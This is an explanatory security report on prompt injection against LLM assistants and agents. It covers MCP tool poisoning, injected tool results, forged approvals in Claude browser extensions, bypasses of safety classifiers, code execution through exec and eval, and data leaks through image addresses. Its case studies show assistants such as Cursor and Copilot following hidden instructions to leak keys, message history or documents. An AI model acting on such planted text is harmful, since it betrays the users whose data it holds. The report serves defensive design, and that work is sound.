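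For the repair firm this would be a serious fault, since most of its customers' emails are requests. The assistant has to move a customer's own appointment when asked but ignore a request to move a neighbour's, and the wording of the two requests can be identical. If training made the assistant too cautious, the firm would learn of it from customer complaints long before any security alert.

The choice of training attacks matters too. Developers often generate them with automated tools, and He and colleagues compared the attacks found by PISmith with those found by an older tool, RL-Hammer. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each set, then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks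 from a different benchmark. Under the most successful of the three, the copy trained on PISmith's larger set carried out the attacker's task in 19 of the 40 cases, compared with 11 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's set.

The larger set also produced the weaker agent in two of the other three comparisons. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes this as agents becoming easier to hijack after training on more attacks, but the comparison is with agents trained on fewer attacks. The result is no reason to skip training. According to Zorz, the researchers picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them against the untrained Qwen3-4B, so training on either set probably helped. Outside the 19-to-11 result, the gaps are one or two tasks out of 40. The two tools also differ in more than the number of attacks they find, so the experiment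 can't show that quantity itself did harm.

He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it can collect rewards by rewording the trick for task after task. To check this, they had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, extracted a set of common techniques from the descriptions, and scored from 0 to 1 how well those techniques explained attacks from another source. The score for RL-Hammer's techniques levelled off near 0.20 for Qwen3-4B. PISmith's score stagnated or drifted down after the early rounds, even as the number of working attacks it had found kept growing.

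Their own system gives the attacking model an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique not yet in the collection, and its score reached about 0.60. Agents trained on the resulting attacks almost never fell for prewritten injections. Attackers who kept rewriting their text, with around 250 tries per task, still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks across three models. The trained Qwen3-4B also finished slightly more of the ordinary tasks than the original, 65% against 62%, so a model can become more resistant without becoming less useful.

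When a supplier says it trained a model on thousands of attacks, the buyer should ask how many different techniques those attacks used and whether anyone tested the model on techniques left out of training.

### A second model as a guard

A guard model reads an email, web page or tool result before the main model does, and blocks it if it looks like an attack. It can also check database rows or a tool call that the main model has written. A team can add a guard without changing the main model and update it when new attacks appear.

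The guard is itself a language model, and it reads text that an attacker may have written. *LLMs Are Not Security Mitigations*, on timkellogg.me, describes an application that generates a database query, has a model review it, and then runs it. Someone who can influence the query may be able to plant text in it that causes the model to approve it. A second reviewing model would have the same weakness. The AI Now Institute found the problem in agents that people use to assess the security of outside material, where an injection in the material can expose the user to the attack the agent was supposed to detect.

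A review by a second model can stop some attacks, because many attackers aren't competent and getting past two models can be harder than getting past one. The blog post goes too far when it concludes that such a review has no value because a competent attacker will always get past it. But the benefit is easy to overestimate. Suppose the main model follows 2% of injections and the guard model misses 10%. The combined rate is 0.2% only if the two models fail independently. An attacker will look for text that works on both, and if every injection that works on the main model also gets past the guard, the rate stays at 2%.

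The guard also raises false alarms. If the repair firm gets 1,000 emails a day, one of them an attack, and the guard wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, staff will see about ten false alarms for each real attack and may stop checking. If the application instead rejects flagged text automatically and tries again, the repeated checks can use up its allowance of model calls and cause an outage, according to the post on timkellogg.me. Discarding a whole email because of one suspicious sentence also loses the customer's actual request.

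The post recommends running the guard as a passive monitor, which records its verdicts and blocks nothing. This gives the firm an estimate of how often people attack the service without adding a new way for it to fail. Blocking makes more sense where a false alarm does little harm, for example if the application can hold a flagged email for a person to read that afternoon.

An automatic safety check can also score perfectly in testing and still fail against a targeted attack. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes Auto Mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Auto Mode replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check, and became the default in August 2026. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger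 then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

Sampling error can't explain the difference. If all 720 runs were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4%, and even if the ten runs of each scenario counted as one, the limit would be about 4%. These limits apply only to attacks like the ones tested, and Rehberger's attack was different. According to Heaton, it never told the model to do anything harmful, so a check for malicious instructions would have found nothing.

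### Whether a lower rate is enough

David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, argued that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully removed. OpenAI acknowledged the same in December 2025, according to The Decoder. In experiments since then, better models, written restrictions and training all reduced the number of successful attacks in some tests, but none was guaranteed to stop every attack.

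There is still a good case that better models matter. With an adaptive attacker and 200 attempts, the attack success rate for coding fell from 2.09% in Opus 4.8 to 0.41% in Fable 5. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also tried techniques like those in an earlier study of database attacks and could not get them to work on the newer models. Many attackers will have nothing better than these older techniques. A firm that suffers a fifth as many successful attacks has less damage to repair, even if it can't stop the last few.

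One position is about guarantees and the other about frequency, so they conflict less than they seem to. A low success rate is less reassuring the more times an attacker can try. If each email independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, someone who sent a thousand would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Limiting the number of messages would help, but anyone can rent the same commercial model, build a rough copy of the assistant and practise in private. This practice is less reliable because the copy won't have the firm's exact prompt and tools. He and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who knows the defence and can watch the agent's responses, which is the safer assumption when protecting anything valuable.

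The harm a single successful injection can do matters at least as much as how often injections succeed. If an injection moves one customer's appointment, the repair firm can apologise and move it back, so a resistant model and a clear written rule may be enough protection. If an injection reaches the report script, it can expose every customer's details. A more resistant model makes this less likely but doesn't reduce how much is exposed when it happens.

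## Restricting tools and plugins

A hijacked model can do only what its tools permit, so a developer can limit the damage by restricting the tools. The right restriction depends on what is wrong with the tool or plugin. A flawed tool mishandles its arguments, the values the model fills in when it calls the tool. A hostile plugin carries instructions to the model in its description or results. A tool with too much authority works as its programmer intended, but gives everyone access that only some people should have. Fixing one of these faults usually doesn't fix the others.

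### A flawed tool on the user's own computer

The MCP server aws-mcp-server lets an AI assistant manage an Amazon Web Services account. Its tool took a whole command as a line of text and ran it on the user's computer. The code first checked that the line began with the name of Amazon's command-line program and did not directly call certain critical services. Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) explains that a line could pass this check and still contain a second command chosen by an attacker. The flaw is CVE-2025-5277.

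Servers like this one usually run on the user's own machine and exchange text directly with the assistant, so a stranger on the internet can't send them commands directly. But the assistant's model composes commands from everything in the prompt, so a stranger can influence those commands through any text of theirs that ends up there. In Snyk's demonstration, a developer copied a stranger's code repository containing a file with a disguised instruction, then referred the coding assistant Cursor to that file. When the developer asked for a list of the account's storage folders, the model added the attacker's command to the legitimate one.

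The attack could work only if the developer referred directly to the poisoned file; copying the repository was not enough. Snyk reported the flaw on 8 April 2025, and the maintainer finished fixing it two days later, after Snyk pointed out that the first attempt had missed some of the vulnerable code. GCVE's *CVE-2025-5277* (2025) lists versions before 1.3.0 as affected. NVD's *CVE-2025-5277 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, shows a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, which Snyk assigned.

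A local server can also be open to other programs on the same machine. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* describes a WhatsApp MCP server with a local component that required no password or key. Any program running under the same user could send messages from the WhatsApp account. It could also read the user's private files, because the component accepted any file path. Version 0.2.1 fixed this.

### A plugin that instructs the model

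A plugin's supplier writes the tool descriptions that enter the prompt, so a hostile supplier can put malicious instructions there without needing a programming flaw. *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, called this attack "tool poisoning". In one test, Invariant gave Cursor an addition tool whose description contained hidden instructions. Cursor read the user's private login keys and passed them to the tool as an extra argument. In another test, a similar tool caused Cursor to send every email to the attacker, even when the user named a different recipient. The email tool was legitimate and came from another server.

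Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published six days later, describes an attack on a user who had connected an assistant to a legitimate WhatsApp server and to a second server offering a fact of the day. The second server's description was harmless at installation, and the user approved it. The next time the server started, it supplied a new description that changed how the model used WhatsApp, and the assistant sent the user's message history to the attacker. The model never had to call the fact-of-the-day tool. Some applications showed users the original description but did not notify them when it changed.

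Sandboxing the hostile server would not have prevented this, because the server only supplied text. Testing the plugin before adopting it might not reveal the problem either. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) presents a tool description that has no visible effect until an ordinary phrase comes up in conversation. The model then forwards everything said up to that point.

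A legitimate tool can return malicious content. Invariant also got Cursor to leak a user's WhatsApp contacts without a malicious plugin, by sending the user a message that the legitimate server passed on to the model. This was slightly harder than attacking through a tool description. Invariant suggests that training may lead models to give tool results less weight than tool descriptions, though it didn't test this explanation.

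Even a well-known supplier can inject prompts into a tool's results. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer using the company's official command-line tool received error responses containing prompts for AI agents to provide the computer's login name and public internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, tools and operating instructions. The developer's cloud queries required none of this. On 2 December 2026 Alibaba Cloud described the text as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop returning countermeasures in the form of prompts.

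Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it sent such prompts, but most of the technical detail comes from one developer, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. The company blamed a high rate of requests, but the developer also got the text in reply to a single request. The developer disclosed nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent did.

The responses came over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. A certificate identifies the sender but does not establish what the sender is entitled to request. A cloud provider is entitled to answer a query about a customer's servers, but not to direct the customer's agent, so its replies are untrusted input under this report's definition.

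### A lookup that served anyone

The shop chatbot described by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian disclosed other customers' details without a mishandled argument or a hostile plugin. It took an order number from the visitor's message and passed it to a lookup function, which fetched the matching record. Nothing checked whether the visitor had logged in or owned the order. Order numbers were predictable, and a visitor could try as many as they liked, including several in one message.

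The system didn't check whether the visitor had a right to see the record. Checking the form of each argument would have made no difference, because the attacker supplied genuine order numbers. A more resistant model might not have helped much either, since the chatbot's job was to look up orders by number.

### A click that no user made

Such a check works only if the software can identify the source of each request. Claude in Chrome, formerly Claude for Chrome, is a browser extension, a small program added to a web browser. It lets Anthropic's model read pages and act on sites where the user has logged in. In April 2026 the security company LayerX found that another extension could send arbitrary prompts to the Claude extension, which trusted requests from the claude.ai web page without checking which program had issued them.

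Anthropic responded in May by limiting requests from the page to nine fixed tasks. Three of them read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. A task starts when someone clicks a particular element on the page. Browsers label each click to show whether a person or a script made it, but TechRadar (2026) reports that Ax Sharma of Manifold Security found the Claude extension never read the label. Any other extension that could run a script on claude.ai could therefore fake the click. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that the May change restricted what a caller could request but did not check who the caller was.

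Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the extension's default mode, where the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. It rated the flaw 9.6 in the optional "Act without asking" mode, where the task ran silently. The result was the same with three different Claude models because the missing check was in the extension's code.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed the report, saying that LayerX's earlier one already covered the underlying problem. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and found that the check was still missing. There was no patch as of 14 July. Anthropic's late-August announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, doesn't mention the flaw, and there was still no clear public confirmation of a fix in early December. The announcement does describe a new default,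 in which a safety classifier, the same mechanism as in Claude Code's Auto Mode, approves most actions in the user's place. The lower of Manifold's two ratings relied on manual approval, which is therefore no longer standard, although users can switch it back on. An administrator should assume the problem persists and remove extensions that don't need access to claude.ai.

Other companies' products have had the same weakness. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that Forever Security demonstrated it on five products, including Google's Chrome, Microsoft's Edge and Claude in Chrome. In each, the part of the assistant inside the browser accepted commands from one trusted web page, and an extension with two common permissions could insert its own code into that page. Google fixed its version in January 2026 and Microsoft fixed its own in July. Checking the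 label on a click would block the attack Manifold found, but might not stop an extension that controls the trusted page.

### Narrow functions and checked arguments

The first control is to replace general functions with narrow, typed ones. A general function accepts a command or web address and acts on it. A typed function specifies the kind of value each argument must be, such as a date, a number or an item from a fixed list. If users of aws-mcp-server had needed only a list of their storage folders, a function that did only that and accepted no free text would have left no place to insert a second command.

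Some developers instead keep the general function and approve certain commands in advance. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts how Will Vandevanter of Trail of Bits defeated this arrangement in October 2025. Several agents ran familiar search and file-management commands without asking the user. The agents checked each command's name but not its options, some of which could start other programs. Common command-line programs have so many options that listing all the dangerous ones is impractical.

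Narrow functions take more work to build, and an assistant with only these can't handle a request that nobody foresaw. A shop's assistant rarely needs that flexibility, but a coding assistant does, so coding assistants tend to keep a general tool for running commands. Protecting them depends more on isolating those commands, as with generated code.

The second control is validation, in which ordinary code checks each argument immediately before the tool acts. Declaring an argument as text allows any text, so the code must also check that the text is acceptable. TicketOracle's assistant, for example, could fetch any web address. For applications like it, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the model supply only an event's identifier, which the application checks and then uses to build the address.

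If a tool has to accept an address, they advise converting it to a standard form before checking it, because the same destination can be written in several ways. The code should then refuse internal destinations and redirects to them. It should also work out which file a given path refers to and confirm that the file is inside the permitted folder. The WhatsApp server in CVE-2026-46555 lacked this check.

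Validation fails when the checking code and the program that receives the value interpret it differently. In aws-mcp-server, the check treated a line of input as one AWS command, but the shell ran two commands. Passing the program's name and each argument separately, without a shell, removes much of this ambiguity. Logging rejected calls also helps, because a sudden increase may mean that someone is probing the tool or that a new model fills in the arguments differently.

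### Authorisation against the end user's identity

After validating a call, the software must check whether the user may perform that action on that record. It should take the user's identity from a login or another check completed before the model read anything. If the model fills in the identity as an argument, an injection can change it.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that lookups search only the records the current user may see. A search for another customer's order number then returns nothing, whatever instructions the model has received. This restores the separation Hardy wanted in the Tymshare compiler between the program's own authority and its user's.

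Per-user authorisation limits an injected agent to its user's own rights, which may be extensive. If a manager's assistant reads a hostile email, the check still allows any action the manager could legitimately take. It therefore protects customers from each other much better than it protects powerful users from a stranger's message. Narrow functions and human approval matter more for these users.

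### Reviewing, pinning and separating plugins

Snyk advises treating MCP servers as untrusted third-party code. A reviewer should read the code and the full description that the model will receive, since the application may show users only a summary. The reviewer should look for any sentence about other tools, files, or what to hide from the user, and for anything unrelated to the tool's purpose, such as a mention of email in the description of a tool that adds numbers.

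The application should then pin the approved version. Invariant recommends recording a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the contents) and comparing it before each use. If the supplier changes even one word of the description, the hash changes, and the application can refuse to load the tool until someone reviews it again. This check would have caught the fact-of-the-day server on its second start.

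Pinning a plugin also keeps any flaws in the pinned version. A team that had pinned aws-mcp-server at a version before 1.3.0 would have kept the command-injection flaw until someone approved an update, so anyone who pins a plugin also needs to follow its security notices. And if a plugin runs on its supplier's servers, a hash of the description doesn't verify the code behind it or the results it returns. The Alibaba Cloud developer also found the injected text in responses to a second program, which suggests that the text came from the service and that pinning the command-line tool would not have kept it out.

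Plugins also need separation from each other. Applications commonly put the descriptions of all connected tools in one prompt, where each description can affect how the model uses the other tools. A developer can instead make a separate model call for each task and include only the tools that task requires.

A second Snyk demonstration shows why the combination of tools matters. An agent had one server that fetched web pages and another that converted files to plain text without limiting which files it would open. Hidden text on a web page led the agent to open a private file with the converter and send its contents out through the fetching tool. Snyk recommends isolating each server in a container as a basic precaution. This can limit which files a flawed converter reaches, but it doesn't stop text from one tool influencing how the model uses another.

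Separate model calls are no longer isolated from each other if one passes its text directly to the next. Ordinary code should pass on only the values the next task needs, such as a price or a date. This is harder when the task is to summarise a document. Some designs instead track where each piece of data came from as it moves between tools.

### Human approval and what the screen must show

Some actions remain risky despite these restrictions because they are hard to undo, cost money or affect other people. The application can wait for a person to approve these actions, but whether this helps depends on what that person sees.

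In Snyk's demonstration, Cursor asked the developer to approve the altered Amazon command. The command began as the developer expected, and Snyk thinks most people would have accepted it without thinking. In the WhatsApp attack, the approval window showed an unfamiliar phone number where a user would expect a contact's name. The message looked like a short greeting because the stolen history was past the window's right edge and no scroll bar was visible. In the arithmetic test, Cursor's window hid the stolen key completely, even in its expanded view.

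An approval screen should show every argument of the tool call in full, in a form the user can judge. It should show a phone number with the contact's name, or with a warning that the user has never written to that number. For a change to a record, it should show the old and new values. Ordinary code should build the screen from the tool call, since a hijacked model could write a misleading summary. It also helps to show which email or document the model was reading when it proposed the action.

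Each approval should cover one exact call and lapse if any argument changes. LayerX found that Claude's extension did not strongly tie approvals to specific actions, so another program could give consent in the user's place. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* (November 2026) describes a related attack on Claude Dispatch, which lets people send tasks from a phone or browser to an agent on their computer. An extension that controlled the user's logged-in web session could send the agent commands, and software pressed the approval buttons. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman says other Claude features let a web page control a local agent in the same way.

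Weizman concludes that a logged-in session is not evidence that the user authorised a particular command. For dangerous actions, approval should come through a channel that the requesting program can't operate, such as a confirmation on a separate device. This takes the user longer, so it is tolerable only if approval requests are rare.

Frequent requests cause approval fatigue, in which people agree out of habit. If the repair firm's assistant proposed 300 changes a day and each took 30 seconds to review, staff would spend two and a half hours a day on changes that were nearly all harmless, and would probably soon stop reading them. If the firm required approval only for changes of address and refunds, there might be 15 requests a day, which would take less than eight minutes. If the application's log shows that staff approve almost everything within a second or two, the control has probably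 failed. The firm can check by occasionally inserting a test request that staff ought to reject.

Anthropic's classifier is meant to avoid approval fatigue by handling most approvals automatically. It compares each proposed action with the user's original request and blocks actions that don't match. In Anthropic's test with attacks from professional testers, 3.8% of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded without extra safeguards. With the classifier and detectors that scan web content, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. People who click through hundreds of requests may well let more attacks through.

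Those figures measure attacks hidden in web content, where the classifier can compare the action with the user's real request. After a forged click, the attacker has chosen the request, so reading the user's email would match it. A person is better able to stop this attack, because an approval window is suspicious when they haven't asked for anything. The altered Amazon command was harder for a person to notice because the developer had just requested something similar. A firm can use both controls, with the classifier handling routine actions and people approving the few that could do serious harm.

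### The repair firm's order lookup

The repair firm's developers replace the assistant's original lookup with a function that returns only the appliance, the repair status and the appointment. The function takes one argument, the order number, and rejects anything that doesn't fit the firm's numbering format.

The firm's mail software identifies the customer before the model sees the email. It checks that the message came from the domain in the sender's address, finds the customer account with that address, and attaches the account number to the tool call, where the model can't alter it. The lookup searches only that customer's orders. It returns the same reply for another customer's order as for an order number that doesn't exist, so nobody can use it to find out which order numbers are real.

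The tool that sends replies no longer accepts a recipient. The software always sends the reply to the address on file, so someone who forges a customer's address will never see the answer. These changes inconvenience some honest customers. A person who writes from a work address the firm has never seen will get a link to log in instead of an answer.

Suppose the firm also wants a supplier's plugin that quotes prices for spare parts. It reviews the plugin, pins that version, and uses it in a separate model call that receives only a part number. Ordinary code extracts the price and discards any other text. The plugin's description never appears in a prompt that contains a customer's order or the tool for sending email.

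Changing the delivery address for a replacement appliance needs human approval, because a false address could send the appliance to a thief. The approval screen shows the old address, the new address and the customer's email together. The lookup doesn't need approval, since it only shows customers their own orders.

| Control | In the repair firm's assistant | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
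| Narrow, typed function | Returns three fields for one order | Staff ask for exceptions, or developers add a general search |
| Argument validation | Accepts only the firm's order-number format | Database errors caused by malformed order numbers |
| Per-user authorisation | Searches only the sender's own orders | A logged result belongs to a different account |
| Pinned plugin | Loads the parts plugin only if its hash matches | The description in the prompt differs from the reviewed copy |
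| Separation | Passes only a part number and a price | Customer details appear in requests to the supplier |
| Human approval | Covers changes of address for deliveries | Staff approve everything within seconds |

The developers can test the authorisation check without a language model. They create two test customers and call the lookup directly with one customer's account and the other's order number. Unlike a test of the model's resistance, this should give the same result every time, and it will remain valid if the firm changes models. An attacker who has taken over a customer's mailbox would still pass the check, but could look up only that customer's repairs.

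## Running, displaying and parsing what the model writes

The repair firm's new order lookup accepts only an order number, so a hijacked model can do little with it. The Friday report is harder to restrict because the model writes a whole script, the server runs it and the manager reads the result in a browser. Text becomes active when other software interprets it. An interpreter can run it as a program, a template engine or browser can turn it into a page, and a parser can turn it into a function call. The interpreting software determines what the text can do, and often allows far more than the developer intended.

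### From a question to running code

Early language models were unreliable at arithmetic, so developers had them write short programs to do the calculation. LangChain, a widely used framework for building LLM applications, did this with a component called LLMMathChain. It put the user's question into a prompt that asked for code, and the model replied with a few lines of Python. LangChain passed those lines to Python's `exec` function, which runs any text as a program, and returned the result.

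Nothing checked whether the model's output was a sum before `exec` ran it. Anyone who got the model to write a different program could run it on the application's server, with access to the application's files and passwords. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in a Spanish catalogue of software flaws, lists every version up to 0.0.131 as affected and rates the severity 9.8 out of 10.

A calculator doesn't need access to files or passwords, and LangChain's repair gave it a narrower tool. It replaced `exec` with numexpr, a library that evaluates mathematical expressions, according to *CVE-2023-29374*, an AI-generated summary from the security company Wiz. But GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631*, published in September 2023, reports that an attacker could still run arbitrary code through numexpr's evaluation function in LangChain 0.0.245. Version 0.0.308 patched the vulnerability.

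Two flaws in Langroid, the agent framework mentioned earlier, follow the same route with more steps in between. One, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025), affects an agent that answers questions about a collection of documents. When the user asks a question, the model fills in a query plan, a form with a field for any calculation the answer requires. Langroid then passes that field's contents to the evaluation function of pandas, a Python library for tables of data.

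OSV's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025) describes a similar vulnerability in TableChatAgent, which answers questions about data tables and is closer to what the repair firm does. Version 0.53.15 addressed both vulnerabilities in May 2025 by filtering expressions before evaluating them, and the developers added warnings to the documentation.

### Filters inside the language

A bypass for the new data-table filter appeared in less than a year. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25481* (2026) describes the bypass, which worked in every version up to 0.59.31. One of the filter's checks did not stop the evaluation when it found a forbidden value, and an attacker could combine permitted operations to reach a function that runs arbitrary code.

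In July 2026 the same agent needed another fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026), rated 10 out of 10 for severity, concerns a setting that allows fuller expressions. The developers had tried to confine these expressions by giving them no local variables. But Python supplies its built-in functions to any expression unless the programmer removes them separately, and some of those functions can load other modules and run commands. Version 0.65.2 fixed this, and was the feature's third security update in 14 months.

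Even a careful developer could write a filter that fails in these ways, because Python objects carry references to their own internals, through which a program can often reach the rest of the language. The developer has to anticipate every such route, because an attacker needs only one, and a new version of a library can open another. The code runs in the same process as the application, so if the filter fails, nothing else confines it.

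*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) had already reported filters failing in this way. RCE, or remote code execution, means running code on someone else's machine. The researchers' tool, LLMSmith, traces calls backwards through a framework, from functions that execute code to the functions that application developers call. The researchers then checked by hand which of these paths an attacker could use.

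The study examined 11 frameworks and found 20 flaws in ten of them. The abstract attributes the flaws to all 11, but the detailed results show none in Auto-GPT, which ran its code in a container. Nineteen of the flaws allowed code execution, and one allowed reading and writing files. An attacker could trigger 17 of them through a prompt, while the other three required a crafted file or a direct request to the server. Thirteen of the flaws received CVE identifiers. Other publications give different totals. For example, *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023), which relied on an earlier version of the study, reports 13 flaws in six frameworks.

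Several frameworks had tried filtering. PandasAI, which answers questions about tables, restricted the keywords and functions that generated code could use, but the researchers got past the restrictions. They also bypassed an earlier fix in LlamaIndex by using a third-party library that the fix did not cover.

The researchers next tried attacks on 51 applications that they thought might use such frameworks. The attacks succeeded on 17, 16 by running code and one through SQL injection. In 14 cases the attacker could take lasting control of the server. The success rate of one in three is hard to interpret because 13 of the applications were malfunctioning and ten could not run code at all. The attacks worked on 17 of the remaining 28. They succeeded on 14 of the 24 applications whose source code the researchers could read, compared with 3 of the other 27.

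These figures date from the GPT-3.5 era. A current model would probably refuse some of the same requests, but its replies could still reach the interpreter.

### Templates and web pages

A template engine produces emails and web pages by filling gaps in fixed text with values such as a customer's name. Most engines also evaluate expressions, for example to add up a bill or repeat a line for each item. The developer is supposed to write the template and pass in the changing text as values.

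Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a template-injection case in which the engine received the model's reply as the template, so an expression in the reply could run an operating-system command. The solution is to keep the template fixed and insert the reply as a value. Template engines, unlike prompts, can keep instructions and data separate, but only if the developer passes the reply as data.

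Web pages are written in HTML, in which certain characters mark the start of a heading, an image or a script. If an application puts a model's reply into a page unchanged, the browser treats any of those characters in the reply as markup and may run a script that the reply contains.

In late 2024, DeepSeek's chat site ran code that its model wrote. Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI* describes how Johann Rehberger asked the model for examples of malicious web code, one of which ran in Rehberger's own browser. Attacking one's own account is harmless, so Rehberger looked for a way to reach someone else's. The site let users upload documents for analysis. Rehberger prepared a file that contained malicious code, disguised by encoding, and an instruction to decode it. The model wrote out the decoded code, and the page ran it.

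The code could read the token that kept the user logged in, which was enough to take over the account. Rehberger displayed the token without sending it anywhere. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after the report. A filter on uploaded files would probably have missed the attack, because the dangerous text appeared only in the model's output.

The standard remedy is output encoding. Just before displaying the text, the application replaces each character that has a special meaning in HTML with a code that makes the browser show the character instead of acting on it. For example, `<` becomes `&lt;`. This works whether the text came from a stranger, came from a decoded file or was produced by the model by mistake. Text inside a web address or a script follows different rules from text in a paragraph, so the encoding has to suit the destination.

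Encoding the model's output is harder in chat applications because users want headings, tables and bold type. A developer can encode everything first and then allow a short list of harmless formatting elements. The list should leave out anything that runs code, and images and links need separate treatment. To catch failures, developers can put a harmless marked-up phrase in a test record and check that every page shows it as plain characters.

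Saved output needs the same encoding as a live reply. If an application stores the model's text in a report or support ticket but encodes it only in the chat window, any script in the text may run when a colleague opens the record. That colleague may have more access than the person who started the conversation. Quarkslab's *From Prompt to Pwned* describes a security exercise in which testers exploited a chain of flaws, starting with an application's trust in its model, to get from an ordinary account to an administrator's.

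### Data that leaves in an image address

A page can leak data without running any script. To show an image, a browser requests it from the address given in the page. If that address contains a customer's details, whoever runs the server receives them.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and the company files that user has access to. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the attack, which the company Aim Security demonstrated in January 2025. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions to the model. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents. Its answer included an image whose address contained sensitive details from those documents, and the employee's software fetched the image automatically.

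Microsoft had several defences against this, and the attack got past each of them:

- A classifier looked for prompt injections, but the email was worded as an ordinary request to its human reader.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link and missed a less common one.
- A content security policy, which tells the browser where a page may load things from, blocked unknown sites. One of the approved Microsoft services would itself fetch an outside address on request, so the data could leave through that.

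Other developers can learn the most from the policy's failure. An allow-list of sites works only if every listed site keeps what it receives, and a service that forwards requests does not. Anyone who maintains such a list needs to know who owns each site and what an attacker could make it do.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives two severity scores, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US government's vulnerability database, and notes that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. This overstates the evidence, because the only known attacks were the researchers' own.

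EchoLeak's method was less new than the title of the paper about it suggests. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, reported in February 2024, in which an email made the assistant gather data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The user had to click that link for the attack to work. EchoLeak used an image instead, so the user only had to ask Copilot a question.

Output encoding alone would not have stopped EchoLeak if the application then treated images as harmless formatting and allowed them. The simplest control is to display no images or links from the model. Amazon did this for links after researchers found a similar leak in Amazon Q for Business. Users lose clickable sources, but ordinary code can restore many of them. At the repair firm, for instance, the model could write an order number and the software could turn it into a link to the firm's own order page.

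Controls on the page can't stop a leak that starts on a server. In ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, a crafted email led the research agent to visit a URL containing data from the user's inbox. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser or their company's logs. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by early August 2025. Preventing such requests requires outbound network rules on the machines where the agent runs.

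### Code that runs while software reads a tool call

The model produces only text. Before the application can run the checks on tool arguments described earlier, a parser has to find the tool's name in that text and convert each argument into a number, date or other type. If the parser is unsafe, an attack can succeed before any of the application's checks begin.

CVE-2025-9141 was a flaw of this kind in vLLM, a program that many organisations use to run language models on their own servers. According to CIRCL's *GHSA-79J6-G2M3-JGFW* (2025), the parser for the Qwen3 Coder model passed any argument whose type it didn't recognise to Python's `eval` function, which evaluates text as a Python expression. If someone got the model to put code in such an argument, the parser would run it on the server. The flaw affected only servers where the operator had switched on tool calling and chosen this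 parser, so many installations were not exposed.

The attacker also had to be logged in, which is why Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw "important" instead of "critical". This requirement may protect less than it appears to. When an assistant sends customers' emails to a shared model server, the assistant is the logged-in user, and a stranger's email might influence the arguments the model writes.

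A parser can also fail by taking too long. OSV's *CVE-2025-48887* (2025) describes another vLLM parser that searched for tool calls with a very complicated text pattern. Certain inputs made the search so slow that the server could become unusable. The flaw did not allow code execution. It affected versions from 0.6.4 up to but not including 0.9.0.

Developers can avoid both problems by having the model write calls in a plain data format such as JSON and using a standard parser that only reads data. The parser should reject unknown types instead of guessing, and limit both the length of a call and the time spent parsing it. If a new model's calls start to fail, developers will be tempted to make the parser more forgiving, but a forgiving parser can end up executing code contained in a call, as vLLM's could because it used `eval`.

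### Ways to confine generated code

Encoding and safe parsing stop text from running as code, but the report script is meant to run, so the developer has to limit what it can reach. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies of AI-assisted programming and found that most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement. A sandbox is an environment that confines running code without depending on anyone to recognise the code as hostile.

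The most secure option is to run no generated code. Developers write a fixed set of reports, and the model only picks one and fills in the dates. A restricted evaluator allows a little more, such as arithmetic on named columns. Both use little extra time or memory, but they can't handle requests that nobody planned for.

The other options differ mainly in how much the generated code shares with the rest of the server. With a filter inside the language, the code shares everything except the functions the filter blocks. A container gives the code its own view of files, processes and the network, but the code still relies on the server's kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs use the kernel's services through system calls, and a flaw in how the kernel handles one call can let the code escape the container.

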